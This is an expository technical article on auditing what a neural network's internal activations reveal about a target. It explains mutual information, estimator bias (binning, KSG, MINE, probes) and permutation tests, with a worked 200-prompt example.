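# Testing whether a model's internal representation carries information about a target: permutation tests of mutual information and conditional independence

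## What the audit asks and the quantities it uses

A trained neural network computes many internal numbers, called activations, from each input before it produces an output. Researchers can record these activations and test whether some part of them is statistically related to a target, such as the network's output or a label that people have given the input. That part may be a single neuron, a feature (a pattern in the activations that researchers have isolated and treat as one variable), or the whole vector of activations at one layer.

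An auditor might use such a test to check a suspicion that a feature responding to a patient's ethnicity influences a medical model's advice. Another might use it to check whether an attempt to remove all information about sex from a hiring model has worked. Both need a measure of how strongly two variables are related and a way to tell a real relationship from chance variation in the sample.

Four letters cover the variables involved:

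- X is the full input, for instance the text of a prompt.
- T is the representation under audit, recorded once per example.
- Y is the target.
- Z is the conditioning variable: what the auditor already knows about the example and wants to hold fixed, such as its topic or length.

"Conditional independence audit" is a fair description of this practice but not a settled term. The practice joins two lines of work. Statisticians test whether variables are independent, and *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (2025) lists causal discovery and the fairness of predictors among the problems that rest on the conditional form of such tests. Researchers on neural networks, for their part, have a tradition of probing: they train a small model, the probe, to predict a property from the activations, and take its success as a sign that the activations contain the property. Pimentel,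 Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, brought the two together by defining probing as the estimation of mutual information, a quantity explained below. (Their T is the label and their R the representation, which can confuse a reader who moves between papers.)

Closely related methods have other names. Vitale and Bonchi base what they call an audit framework on conditional independence, but they apply it to rankings of people produced by a mechanism nobody can query, so it does not examine a model's internals. *Investigating Neural Network Training on a Feature Level Using Conditional Independence* tests whether networks, including melanoma classifiers, use the information in human-defined features, and tracks how this use changes during training.

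### Entropy, independence and mutual information

The measure starts from uncertainty. Polyanskiy and Wu (2023), in *Information Theory*, credit Claude Shannon with the formal definition of information and John Tukey with the word "bit" for its unit. The entropy of Y, written H(Y), is the average uncertainty about its value:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

The sum runs over the values that Y can take. A yes-or-no answer that is yes half the time has an entropy of 1 bit. If the answer is yes nine times in ten, the entropy falls to 0.47 bits. If it is always yes, the entropy is 0 because there is no uncertainty.

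Conditional entropy, H(Y|T), is the uncertainty about Y that remains on average once T is known. To get it, take the examples with each value of T separately, compute the entropy of Y among them, and average the results in proportion to how common each value of T is. Mutual information is the difference:

I(T;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|T)

An equivalent formula works directly from how often each pair of values occurs:

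I(T;Y) = Σ p(t,y) log₂ [ p(t,y) / (p(t) p(y)) ]

The ratio in brackets is the actual frequency of a pair divided by the frequency it would have if the two variables were independent. Swapping T and Y does not change the formula, so a large mutual information does not show which variable influences the other, or whether either does.

Two variables T and Y are independent when p(t,y) = p(t) p(y) for every pair of values. Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University show that this is equivalent to p(y|t) = p(y). Knowing T then does not change the probabilities of Y, so T is useless for predicting Y. The course notes *Mutual Information* explain that mutual information is never negative and equals zero exactly when the variables are independent.

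Mutual information is zero exactly when two variables are independent. Correlation lacks this property. Independent variables always have zero correlation, but Shah (2025) points out in *Conditional independence* that the reverse holds when the variables are jointly Gaussian and fails in general. Suppose a neuron takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, and the model outputs yes whenever the value is not 0. Theneuron's value determines the answer, yet the correlation between them is zero. Their mutual information is 0.92 bits, which is the answer's full entropy.

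Conditional mutual information applies the same idea with Z held fixed:

I(T;Y|Z) = H(Y|Z) − H(Y|T,Z)

One can also compute the mutual information between T and Y among the examples with each value of Z and take the weighted average. The result is zero exactly when T and Y are independent within every value of Z. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2010) read the quantity as the extra information that one variable gives about the target and another does not, which follows from the chain rule:

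I(T,Z;Y) = I(Z;Y) + I(T;Y|Z)

Conditioning can raise mutual information as well as lower it. Suppose two topics are equally common and a feature is on for half the prompts in each. If the model outputs yes when the feature is on in topic A or off in topic B, and no otherwise, the feature alone has zero mutual information with the answer, but its mutual information conditional on the topic is one bit.

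By the data-processing inequality, no computation on a variable can add information about something else. A network computes T from the input X, so T cannot contain more information about a label than X does. Researchers who design estimators use this as a sanity check. *MIST* (2025), for example, checks whether its learned estimator satisfies the inequality and whether it gives zero for independent variables.

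The inequality raises a problem for probing. Pimentel and colleagues assumed that BERT, a widely studied language model, gives every word in every context its own distinct vector. The vectors then lose nothing about the sentence, so they contain the same information about a word's part of speech as the sentence itself. They concluded that probing "may not be a well grounded enterprise at all". In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) accepted the argument but concluded that mutual information is the wrong goal. They argued that a code assigning each sentence a unique integer has the same mutual information with any property as BERT's representation, yet is far less useful. They prefer to measure "usable" information, the part that a stated family of probes (linear ones, for instance) can extract.

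How much this matters for an audit depends on T. A single on-or-off feature discards nearly everything in the prompt, and the little it keeps may or may not carry information about Y. With a full activation vector, the true mutual information is largely fixed in advance, but the amount that the auditor's estimator can detect varies in practice. In the extreme case, Y is the model's own output and T is everything that the later layers receive. The output then depends on the prompt only through T, so T must carry all the information about the output that the prompt does.

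### Carrying information, adding information, using information

An auditor can ask three different things about T and Y:

- Does T carry information about Y? This is the question whether I(T;Y) is above zero.
- Does T carry information about Y beyond what Z already provides? Here the quantity is I(T;Y|Z).
- Does the model use the information in T to produce its output?

A positive result on one question does not imply a positive result on the next. For example, if a feature is on only for medical prompts, and the model answers "yes" more often to those prompts, the feature carries information about the answer. But someone who already knows the prompt's topic learns nothing more about the answer from the feature.

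Subtracting one score from another, a common shortcut for measuring what T adds, can mislead. Hewitt's *Conditional Probing and Usable Information* gives an example from part-of-speech tagging. A baseline that sees each word without its context gets 75% of the tags in a sentence right. A second representation encodes a word's tag only when it differs from that word's usual tag, and a probe on this representation alone gets 25%. The difference of −50 points makes the representation look like a failure, but a probe that receives both scores 25 points above the baseline, because the representation supplies exactly the tags that the baseline misses.

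Pimentel and colleagues subtract I(Z;Y) from I(T;Y). They prove that for true mutual information the difference equals I(T;Y|Z) when the baseline Z is a function of the representation T, and so has no information that T lacks. A prompt's topic is rarely a function of a single feature, so an auditor who wants to know what the feature adds should estimate I(T;Y|Z) directly rather than subtract two separate estimates.

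Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, note that a representation can encode information that no later computation uses. They consider probing appropriate for auditing whether sensitive information is encoded, but not for claiming that the model uses a property. The same caution applies when Y is the model's output. Although T comes before Y in the computation, an association between them doesn't show that T influences Y, because another part of the network may drive both. Evidence of use has to come from interventions, in which researchers alter T and observe the output.

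Hewitt thinks an extraction result can be useful even without evidence that the model uses the information. Other people may fine-tune the network or feed its middle-layer activations into a new system, and then what is easy to extract matters whether or not the original model relied on it. This seems right for concerns such as stored activations leaking patients' diagnoses, where it is enough that the information is there. It seems beside the point if the concern is that a lending model rejects applicants because of their ethnicity, since the auditor then has to show that the model uses the information.

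### The order of work and a running example

The steps of an audit are few:

1. Choose T, Y and Z, preferably before seeing any results.
2. Collect examples: run the model on a set of inputs and record the three values for each.
3. Estimate I(T;Y), or I(T;Y|Z) if the question is what T adds.
4. Shuffle the values of T among the examples, which breaks any link with Y, and estimate again. Repeat this many times. For the conditional question, shuffle only among examples that share the same Z.
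5. Compare the real estimate with the shuffled ones.
6. Interpret the result, keeping to the question that the chosen quantity can answer.

Researchers in different fields have followed this order. *Bias in OLAP Queries* (2018), a paper on analytical database queries, describes the conditional test in the same notation. It permutes T within each value of Z, recomputes the estimate, and reports the fraction of shuffles whose estimates match or exceed the original. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) tests whether the adjectives in its data depend on gender, and for comparison trains its model from scratch 100 times on shuffled gender labels. For protein language models, *When Can You Trust Neural Critics?* (2026) places the comparison with a null before any interpretation of a score and requires at least three independent replications before a directional claim.

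For example, an auditor runs a model on 200 yes-or-no prompts. T is a feature that is on for 100 prompts and off for the rest, and Y is the model's answer. The auditor has also recorded each prompt's topic, which would be a natural choice for Z but is not used in the calculation below.

| | Answer yes | Answer no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature on | 65 | 35 | 100 |
| Feature off | 35 | 65 | 100 |
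| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

Start with the uncertainty about the answer when the feature is unknown. Half of all answers are yes:

H(Y) = −0.5 log₂ 0.5 − 0.5 log₂ 0.5 = 1 bit

Among the prompts with the feature on, 65% of the answers are yes:

H(Y|T=on) = −0.65 log₂ 0.65 − 0.35 log₂ 0.35 = 0.404 + 0.530 = 0.934 bits

With the feature off the two percentages trade places, and the entropy is again 0.934 bits. Each group makes up half of the sample:

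H(Y|T) = 0.5 × 0.934 + 0.5 × 0.934 = 0.934 bits

The estimated mutual information is what the feature removes:

I(T;Y) = 1 − 0.934 = 0.066 bits

The formula based on pairs gives the same number. The feature is on and the answer is yes in 0.325 of the sample, compared with the 0.25 expected if feature and answer were unrelated, so this cell contributes 0.325 × log₂(0.325/0.25) = 0.123. The feature is on and the answer is no in 0.175 of the sample, which contributes 0.175 × log₂(0.175/0.25) = −0.090. The two cells where the feature is off contribute the same two values, and the four add up to 0.066.

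This value is small, even though the feature raises the accuracy of the best guess from 50% to 65%, because mutual information grows slowly as the split first moves away from 50–50. In a table of the same shape, a 55–45 split would give 0.007 bits, a 75–25 split would give 0.19, and only a perfect split would reach 1.

The estimate of 0.066 bits could still be due to chance. Even if the feature had nothing to do with the answer, two groups of 100 prompts would seldom produce exactly the same number of yeses, and a difference in either direction makes the estimate positive. The auditor still needs to know how large the estimate would typically be for 200 prompts if the feature and the answer were unrelated.

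## Estimating mutual information from activations

Chance differences in either direction raise the estimate, so they do not cancel out over repeated samples. The estimate is therefore too high on average when the feature and the answer are unrelated, by an amount an auditor can calculate in advance.

### The upward bias

The plain calculation from observed frequencies is called the plug-in estimate. When T and Y are independent, the plug-in estimate from a table with R rows and C columns averages about

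(R − 1)(C − 1) / (2n ln 2) bits

for n examples. The formula follows from a standard result about tables of counts. If the cells are well filled, the estimate multiplied by 2n ln 2 approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with (R − 1)(C − 1) degrees of freedom, and the mean of that distribution equals its degrees of freedom.

The running example has two rows and two columns, so the bias is 1/(2 × 200 × 0.693) = 0.0036 bits, which is small compared with the estimate of 0.066 bits. But many features are continuous, and an auditor has to bin their values to make a table. With 50 bins, the formula gives a bias of 49 × 0.0036, or about 0.18 bits, nearly three times the estimate in the example.

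If 200 prompts fill 50 bins equally, each bin holds four prompts. About one bin in eight will contain four identical answers by chance. The estimated uncertainty in those bins is then zero, which inflates the mutual information estimate. An exact calculation for this case gives an average inflation of 0.22 bits. The approximation gives 0.18 because it assumes more prompts per cell.

The usual remedy is the Miller–Madow correction. A plug-in entropy is too low by about (K − 1)/(2n ln 2) bits, where K is the number of different values that occur, so the correction adds this amount back. Mutual information equals H(T) + H(Y) − H(T,Y), and correcting all three entropies gives

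I(corrected) = I(plug-in) + (K_T + K_Y − K_TY − 1) / (2n ln 2)

K_TY is the number of occupied cells, meaning those that contain at least one example. In the running example, the bracketed term is 2 + 2 − 4 − 1 = −1, and the estimate falls from 0.066 to 0.062 bits. With 50 bins and unrelated variables, about 94 of the 100 cells are occupied. The correction then removes about 0.155 bits and leaves about 0.06 bits of bias, roughly as much as the whole signal in the running example. Miller–Madow therefore works well when the bias is small but removes only part of a large bias.

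### Counting in bins

Binning assumes almost nothing about the distribution of the data. The auditor divides the range of T into intervals, either of equal width or with equal numbers of examples, counts how often each interval occurs with each value of Y, and applies the mutual information formula to the counts.

The choice of bins can make the estimate too low or too high. Wide bins discard information, and by the data-processing inequality the binned feature cannot have more true mutual information with Y than the original. Narrow bins bias the estimate upward. If every prompt has its own bin, H(Y|T) is estimated as zero and the mutual information estimate equals H(Y), so even a column of random numbers would appear to carry the full bit of information about the answer.

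Binning also suits only a single feature, or perhaps two, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of features. Eight activations with ten bins each make 100 million cells, nearly all of them empty in any realistic sample. This is why *MIST* describes histogram estimators as scaling very poorly.

### Nearest neighbours

Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger proposed an estimator in 2004 that avoids bins and works with distances between examples. Researchers call it KSG. It proceeds as follows:

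1. Take one example and measure its distance to every other example, using the larger of the distance in T and the distance in Y.
2. Find its k-th nearest neighbour and call that distance ε. The number k is small: *Quantifying Dimensional Independence in Speech* (2026) uses 5.
3. Count the other examples within ε in T alone (n_T) and within ε in Y alone (n_Y).
4. Do this for all N examples and compute

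I(T;Y) ≈ ψ(k) + ψ(N) − average of [ψ(n_T + 1) + ψ(n_Y + 1)]

The digamma function ψ is close to the natural logarithm, so the result is in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits). *CREDIT* (2026) applies KSG to the activation vectors of networks and explains that the estimator measures how often neighbours in the joint space are still neighbours in each variable's own space.

Suppose there are N = 1,000 examples and k = 10, and around a typical example 100 others are close in T and 100 are close in Y. If T and Y were independent, we would expect 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10 examples to be close in both, which matches k. The example therefore contributes about ln(10 × 1,000 / (100 × 100)) = 0. If only 20 examples are close in T and 20 in Y, half of each group are close in both, and the contribution is about ln 25 = 3.2 nats. The counts cannot fall much below k, so the estimate cannot go much above ln(N/k).

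KSG assumes continuous variables whose density changes little within each neighbourhood. Repeated values break this assumption. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) describes five networks on which KSG gave zero or nearly zero while binning and a third estimator gave between 0.2 and 0.9 bits. In each network, between 23% and 78% of the 114 test examples had identical activations in the last hidden layer. In four of the five, nearly all of these examples belonged to one class, so the shared activations were informative about class. The raw KSG estimates were negative on four networks, and the researchers had rounded them up to zero.

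Ties matter for audits because many of the features that researchers isolate from language models are exactly zero on most prompts. For such a feature, an auditor is probably better off giving zero its own bin and estimating mutual information from the bin counts. A yes-or-no target also produces ties. *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that estimators based on decision forests do better than KSG when Y is categorical and T is continuous and high-dimensional.

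KSG's other weakness is high-dimensional data, where even the nearest neighbours are far away. The same paper gives about 20 dimensions as a practical limit. In the 2025 paper *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, KSG did not approach the true value on 500-dimensional data even when the researchers extrapolated to an infinite sample, while neural estimators came close.

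The direction of the error is hard to predict. *MIST* found that KSG underestimated mutual information at medium and high dimensions. *NMINE* (2026) found that KSG overestimated normalised mutual information, which is rescaled by entropy, and that the overestimate grew as the dimension rose from one to eight. The rescaling may explain the difference, because it also requires an estimate of entropy. Because the bias changes with the number of dimensions, subtracting one KSG estimate from another can give impossible results. *When Does Text Inform?* (2026) attributes violations of the chain rule to this changing bias.

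### Neural critics

With large vectors, researchers often train a neural network to do the comparison. Belghazi and colleagues introduced the best-known method of this kind, the Mutual Information Neural Estimator or MINE, in 2018. It trains a critic, a network f that takes a pair (t, y) and returns a score. The critic sees real pairs and shuffled pairs, in which each t comes with the y of a different example. Training maximises

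average of f over real pairs − ln(average of e^f over shuffled pairs)

For any critic f, this quantity is at most I(T;Y) in nats, provided the averages are over the whole population. It equals I(T;Y) when f is ln[p(t,y)/(p(t)p(y))], the logarithm of how much more common a pair is than it would be if T and Y were independent.

In the running example, "feature on, answer yes" and "feature off, answer no" are each 1.3 times as common as they would be under independence, and the other two pairs are 0.7 times as common. The ideal critic therefore scores pairs at ln 1.3 = 0.262 or ln 0.7 = −0.357, and its average over real pairs is 0.65 × 0.262 − 0.35 × 0.357 = 0.046. Over shuffled pairs, the average of e^f is (1.3 + 0.7)/2 = 1, whose logarithm is 0. Subtracting this from the first average gives 0.046 nats, or 0.066 bits, as before.

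InfoNCE, which van den Oord and colleagues introduced in the same year, gives the critic one t and K candidates for y, and the critic must identify the one that was actually paired with t. The estimate is ln K minus the average loss on this task, so it can't exceed ln K, however strong the dependence. With a batch of 64 pairs, the limit is 6 bits. This limit doesn't matter when Y is a yes-or-no answer, which carries at most one bit, but it can make the estimate miss most of the dependence between two activation vectors.

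Both methods give lower bounds, so a low value can mean that the critic is poor rather than that the variables are unrelated. In practice, the estimates can also be too high, because the bounds hold for population averages and a critic trained and scored on the same few hundred examples can overfit to them. Scoring the critic on held-out examples prevents this.

Song and Ermon (2020) found a further problem, which affects MINE even with an ideal critic. The second term of its formula averages the ratio r = p(t,y)/(p(t)p(y)) over shuffled pairs, and the true average is 1. The variance of r over shuffled pairs is the average of r² over those pairs minus 1. This equals the average of r over real pairs minus 1, which is at least e^I − 1, where I is the true mutual information in nats. The variance therefore grows exponentially with I. For the 200 prompts of the running example, the average of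 r has a standard deviation of about 0.02. If the true mutual information were 10 nats, the standard deviation would be at least 1.5 even with 10,000 shuffled pairs.

Song and Ermon's estimator, SMILE, limits how extreme the ratio can get, which reduces the variance but introduces some bias. Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, argue that the problem extends beyond particular estimators. If rare pairs contribute very different amounts from common ones, an average over a modest sample is unreliable even when every estimated ratio is correct. This could well happen with a feature that is on for only a few prompts in a thousand.

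### Probes and usable information

A probe gives a simpler lower bound. Suppose a probe looks at t and assigns a probability q(y|t) to each possible answer. Its cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ q(y|t) over examples with their true answers. This equals H(Y|T) plus a penalty for wrong probabilities, and the penalty is never negative. It follows that

I(T;Y) ≥ H(Y) − cross-entropy

The auditor trains the probe on one part of the data, measures its cross-entropy on the rest, and subtracts that from the entropy of the answers. The difference estimates a lower bound on the mutual information, which Barber and Agakov described in 2004.

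The bound depends on the probe's probabilities as well as its accuracy. In the running example, a probe that gives "yes" a probability of 0.65 when the feature is on and 0.35 when it is off has a cross-entropy of 0.934 bits, and the bound equals the full mutual information of 0.066 bits. An overconfident probe that uses 0.8 and 0.2 instead makes the same guesses and so has the same accuracy, but its cross-entropy is 0.65 × 0.322 + 0.35 × 2.322 = 1.022 bits, which makes the bound −0.022 bits. An auditor who sees a negative value should check the probe's calibration before concluding anything about T.

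This method suits a yes-or-no target well. H(Y) is easy to estimate, the held-out examples protect against memorisation, and the remaining error mostly lowers the estimate, so a clearly positive result is strong evidence of dependence. However, a weak probe can miss a real dependence, which is a problem when the auditor wants to report that the representation carries no information about the target.

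Should the auditor then use the most powerful probe available? If the goal is mutual information, yes, because a better probe gives a tighter bound. Pimentel and colleagues drew this conclusion. Hewitt and colleagues, as the previous section described, prefer to ask what a stated family of probes can extract. Xu and colleagues (2020) had given this idea its formal definition, under the name V-information, where V is the family:

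I_V(T→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|T)

H_V(Y|T) is the lowest cross-entropy any probe in V achieves when predicting Y from T, and H_V(Y) is the lowest any probe in V achieves without T. The difference, H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|T), equals ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible function, and measures the information a linear probe can use if V contains only linear probes.

The neuron from the previous section with the values −1, 0 and 1 has 0.92 bits of mutual information with the model's answer but zero linear V-information. The model answers yes whenever the value is not 0, so the value determines the answer. A linear probe can only make "yes" more likely as the value rises or as it falls, and neither helps predict the answer. If the next layer takes the absolute value, a linear probe can extract all 0.92 bits. This computation increases the linear V-information, but by the data-processing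 inequality it cannot increase the mutual information.

This property makes V-information suitable for testing whether a network encodes information in a form that is easy to read. It also means that zero V-information does not establish independence, and that a reported value has little meaning unless the auditor names the family of probes.

### A limit on what any method can guarantee

*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2020) proves a limit on all estimators, so a better one would not remove these difficulties. Suppose a method computes a lower bound on mutual information from N examples, and the bound is correct at least 99% of the time for any distribution of the data. If N is at least 50, the bound will then be at most 2 ln N + 5 nats in at least 96% of samples, whatever the distribution.

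Their simplest argument uses the fact that mutual information is a divergence, the average of ln(p/q) under p, where p is the real distribution of pairs and q is the distribution under independence. Give the method perfect knowledge of p, and let it learn about q only from N samples. Now build a decoy:

q′ = (1 − 1/N) q + (1/N) p

Since q′ is at least p/N everywhere, the ratio p/q′ is at most N, and the divergence between p and q′ is at most ln N. If we draw N samples from q′, then with probability at least 1/4 none of them comes from the small p component. In that case, the sample is indistinguishable from a sample from q.

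A method that is valid for every distribution must be valid for the decoy q′, so its output can exceed ln N on at most 1% of samples from q′. At least a quarter of samples from q′ are indistinguishable from samples of q, so the output can exceed ln N on at most 4% of samples from q, no matter how large the true divergence is.

Auditors do not know p, so McAllester and Stratos prove the 2 ln N + 5 version differently, using entropy. In a sample of N, very rare values almost never occur twice. The sample therefore cannot show whether there are a few times N² rare values or infinitely many, so a conservative estimate has to allow for the smaller number.

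A method would need more than 90 trillion examples to guarantee that the mutual information is at least 100 bits. Ozair, Lynch and colleagues (2019) state more generally, in *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning*, that the sample size has to grow exponentially with the mutual information. McAllester and Stratos also found an error in the original MINE paper, which had claimed that the sample size could grow much more slowly.

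The theorem applies only to guarantees that make no assumptions about the data distribution. An estimator without such a guarantee may still be accurate on data that suit it, and McAllester and Stratos propose one that estimates two entropies separately. Most audits measure values far below the limit. A yes-or-no answer has at most one bit of entropy, so its mutual information with an activation vector is at most one bit, while the limit for 200 examples is 22 bits. The limit matters when an auditor compares two activation vectors and reports a value in the tens of nats.

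### When the true value is infinite

The mutual information between two continuous variables may have no finite value to estimate. A network without randomness computes T from its input X by a fixed rule. If X and T both vary continuously, knowing X determines T to infinitely many decimal places, so I(X;T) is infinite. I(T;Y) is also infinite when Y is a continuous output score that the network computes from T.

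Foresti and colleagues use an example to show where the infinity comes from. Let X be uniform between 0 and 1, and divide that range into n equal intervals. The mutual information between X and the index of the interval that contains it is log₂ n bits, which is 5 bits for 32 intervals, 10 bits for 1,024, and grows without limit as n increases. McAllester and Stratos state the general rule that the mutual information of continuous variables is the supremum of the mutual information between their binned versions, taken over all ways of binning them.

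Researchers get a finite estimate of mutual information by binning the activations T or adding noise to them, but the estimate depends on the bins or noise they choose. Since the input X determines the bin, I(X; binned T) is the entropy of the binned activations, a measure of how evenly they spread over the bins. With 200 distinct prompts and bins fine enough to separate them, the estimate is log₂ 200 = 7.6 bits for any network.

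Noise works in a similar way. If T is Gaussian with variance s² and the researcher adds independent Gaussian noise with variance σ², then

I(X; T + noise) = ½ log₂(1 + s²/σ²)

At low noise levels, halving the standard deviation of the noise adds about one bit to the noisy mutual information. Multiplying all activations by ten adds about 3.3 bits, although the true mutual information stays the same because the operation is reversible. Two layers that differ only in scale would therefore seem to carry different amounts of information. The noisy quantity is still useful because it measures how much of the input someone could recover from activations read at that precision. Researchers need to report the noise level with it and, when comparing layers, justify using the same level for each.

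An auditor should prefer a target with a few discrete values when the question allows it, because the mutual information then cannot exceed H(Y), whatever the form of T.

### How far estimators disagree

In a recent comparison, Foresti and colleagues tested several families of estimators on data with known mutual information and concluded that each family beats the others under some conditions. Nearest-neighbour methods did best on low-dimensional data and needed the least computation.

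Their tests on image data are the closest to an audit. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, and paired activation vectors so that the two vectors in each pair shared a known amount of information about their class. On 16-dimensional vectors, KSG's error was at most 0.01 nats and MINE's was at most 0.02. WKL, another nearest-neighbour estimator, had an error equal to the true value at every level they tested. One version of MINDE, an estimator based on diffusion models, was wrong by about 4 nats when the true value was zero.

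On raw 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, MINE's error rose to between 0.24 and 0.40 nats for true mutual information from 0.5 to 2.3 nats, and KSG did not finish within the time limit. Foresti and colleagues recommend compressing high-dimensional data before estimation, even for neural methods. The CIFAR-10 vectors were a favourable case, though, because the network had learned to separate the classes that the pairs shared.

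Results on small samples were worse. *MIST* compared estimators on samples of 10 to 500 examples with 2 to 32 dimensions. For samples of 300 to 500, KSG had a mean squared error of 27 on one set of distributions, InfoNCE 32, and MINE about 120,000. The paper's own learned estimator had an error of 0.28 on the same set, but it had been trained on those types of distribution. On types that were not in its training data, its error was 8.8 and KSG's was 43. These averages include cases with very high mutual information, where a single failure can dominate the average, so they are a poor guide to accuracy on a yes-or-no target.

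The widest disagreement between estimators on real language-model activations comes from *The Security Budget of Code-LLM Prompt Hardening* (Tai, 2026). Tai measured how much information each of 164 programming prompts shares with a slightly altered version of itself, using the hidden states of code-writing models reduced to eight dimensions. On the same data, and after subtraction of the value for shuffled pairs, MINE gave between 9.8 and 23.5 nats across eleven conditions, while KSG gave between 3.4 and 3.9. In the condition where MINE gave 23.5 nats, KSG gave 3.92.

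Neither the MINE nor the KSG estimates are believable measurements of mutual information. With 164 examples, a guaranteed lower bound would almost never exceed 2 ln 164 + 5 = 15.2 nats, so MINE's highest estimate has no such guarantee. The KSG estimates could be far below the true value, because Tai used k = 3, for which the formula cannot return much more than 4 nats, and the results lie just below that limit. Both estimators still clearly separated real pairs from shuffled ones in all eleven conditions.

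Tai also tested the two on 1,200 artificial examples with known mutual information. All values are in nats:

| True value | KSG, real pairs | KSG, shuffled | MINE, real pairs | MINE, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| 1.53 | 1.31 | 0.01 | 1.76 | 0.38 |

In the first row, MINE's estimate of 0.36 is six times the true value, and the shuffled value of 0.38 shows that all of it is bias. In the second row, the same bias doesn't change the conclusion, because 1.76 is far above 0.38.

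A permutation test makes this comparison systematically. The shuffled copies have the same number of examples, the same bins and the same estimator as the real data, so when T and Y are unrelated, the bias inflates the real and shuffled estimates alike. Bias alone therefore does not invalidate the test, although an estimator as noisy or as biased as MINE in the first row may fail to detect a weak dependence. Bias can still make the raw estimate misleading. With 50 bins and 200 prompts, an auditor should expect an estimate of 0.22 bits from a feature unrelated to the answer, even though this is more than three times the 0.066 bits in the running example.

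## How the permutation test works

Shuffling the answers among the prompts shows how large the estimate would be if the feature and the answer were unrelated. A shuffled copy contains the same feature values and answers as the real data but pairs them at random.

### The procedure

1. Compute the statistic on the real pairs of T and Y.
2. Shuffle the values of Y among the examples at random and leave T where it is.
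3. Compute the statistic again in exactly the same way, with the same bins, the same estimator and the same settings.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are B shuffled values.
5. Report

p = (1 + number of shuffled values at or above the real value) / (1 + B)

The statistic can be any number that tends to rise when T and Y depend on each other, such as an estimate of mutual information or the accuracy of a probe. Shuffling T instead of Y gives the same test, because only the pairing matters. An auditor who reports a dependence whenever p is at most 0.05 has a false-positive rate of at most 5%.

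In the running example, a shuffle deals 100 yeses and 100 noes at random to the two groups of 100 prompts. The number of yeses that land in the group with the feature on averages 50, with a standard deviation of 3.5. The real number, 65, is more than four standard deviations away. Because the possible outcomes are so few, we can calculate exactly how often a shuffle reaches each estimate:

| Answers with the feature on (yes–no, or the reverse) | Estimate (bits) | Shuffles that reach it |
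|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 0 | 100% |
| 53–47 | 0.003 | 48% |
| 55–45 | 0.007 | 20% |
| 58–42 | 0.019 | 3.4% |
| 60–40 | 0.029 | 0.7% |
| 65–35 (real data) | 0.066 | 0.004% |

The shuffled estimates average about 0.0036 bits, which agrees with the bias formula in the previous section. About one shuffle in 27,000 reaches the real estimate of 0.066 bits. If the auditor runs 999 shuffles, there is a 96% chance that none reaches 0.066, in which case the p-value is 1/1,000 = 0.001.

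Most statistics don't allow such an exact calculation, and there are about 9 × 10⁵⁸ ways to assign the answers, too many to try them all. In *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, Phipson and Smyth (2010) trace the use of every permutation to Ronald Fisher in 1935 and the use of a random subset to Meyer Dwass in 1957.

### Why it controls the false-positive rate

The proof assumes that the examples are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from a single source are exchangeable, but prompts written from shared templates may not be. A later section discusses this problem.

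Suppose that T and Y are independent, and hold the column of T values fixed. Given the set of Y values, every ordering of them is then equally likely. Shuffling the Y column produces another random ordering, independent of the original. The real data and the B shuffled copies are therefore B + 1 random orderings of the same Y values, all drawn from the same distribution.

The auditor computes the same statistic on all of them. Without ties, the real value is equally likely to have any rank from 1 (the highest) to B + 1. The p-value is this rank divided by B + 1, so for any threshold α

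P(p ≤ α) = ⌊α(B + 1)⌋ / (B + 1) ≤ α

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With 999 shuffles and a threshold of 0.05, the real value has to be among the top 50 of 1,000, which happens 5% of the time. Ties can only raise the p-value, because the count includes every shuffle that equals the real value.

The argument doesn't depend on the number of examples, the distribution of the activations or the quality of the estimator. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, prove the result for any statistic that the analyst fixes before seeing the data. A test on ten prompts is therefore valid, though it can't give strong evidence. If the feature is on for five of them and matches the answer every time, 2 of the 252 possible arrangements fit as well as the real one, so the p-value will be close to 0.008 however many shuffles the auditor runs.

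The proof requires the set of permitted shuffles to be a group, meaning that carrying out two permitted shuffles in succession, or undoing one, gives another permitted shuffle. Hemerik and Goeman (2014), in *Exact testing with random permutations*, call Phipson and Smyth's proof incomplete because it omits this condition and treats shuffles like independent simulations. The set of all shuffles is a group, and so is the set of shuffles within topics, which the next section uses. "Balanced" shuffles, which require each relabeled group to contain equal numbers from the original groups, do not meet this condition, and Hemerik and Goeman warn that tests based on them can produce too many false positives. Discarding shuffles that look too similar to the real data is therefore a risky way to try to improve on plain shuffling.

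Ties make the test stricter than its stated threshold. In the running example, a 57–43 split gives a p-value of about 0.066 and a 58–42 split gives about 0.034, and no p-value in between is possible. A 5% threshold therefore produces false positives only 3.4% of the time. Rounding can make a program miss ties, because its estimates for two tables with the same mutual information may differ in the sixteenth decimal place. The program can avoid this by treating any shuffled value within a tiny tolerance of the real one as a tie.

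### The added 1 and the lowest possible p-value

It seems natural to report the plain fraction of shuffles that reach the real value, b/B, without adding 1 to either number. Phipson and Smyth show that this gives too many false positives. When T and Y are independent, the count b is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to B, so

P(b/B ≤ α) = (⌊αB⌋ + 1) / (B + 1)

If the p-value is computed as b/B, 20 shuffles and a threshold of 0.05 give a false-positive rate of 2/21, or 9.5%. With 1,000 shuffles and a threshold of 0.001, the rate is 2/1,001, about twice the threshold. The rate never falls below 1/(B + 1), however strict the threshold, because b is 0 with that probability by chance alone. Adding 1 to both b and B counts the real data as one of the B + 1 orderings, as in the proof.

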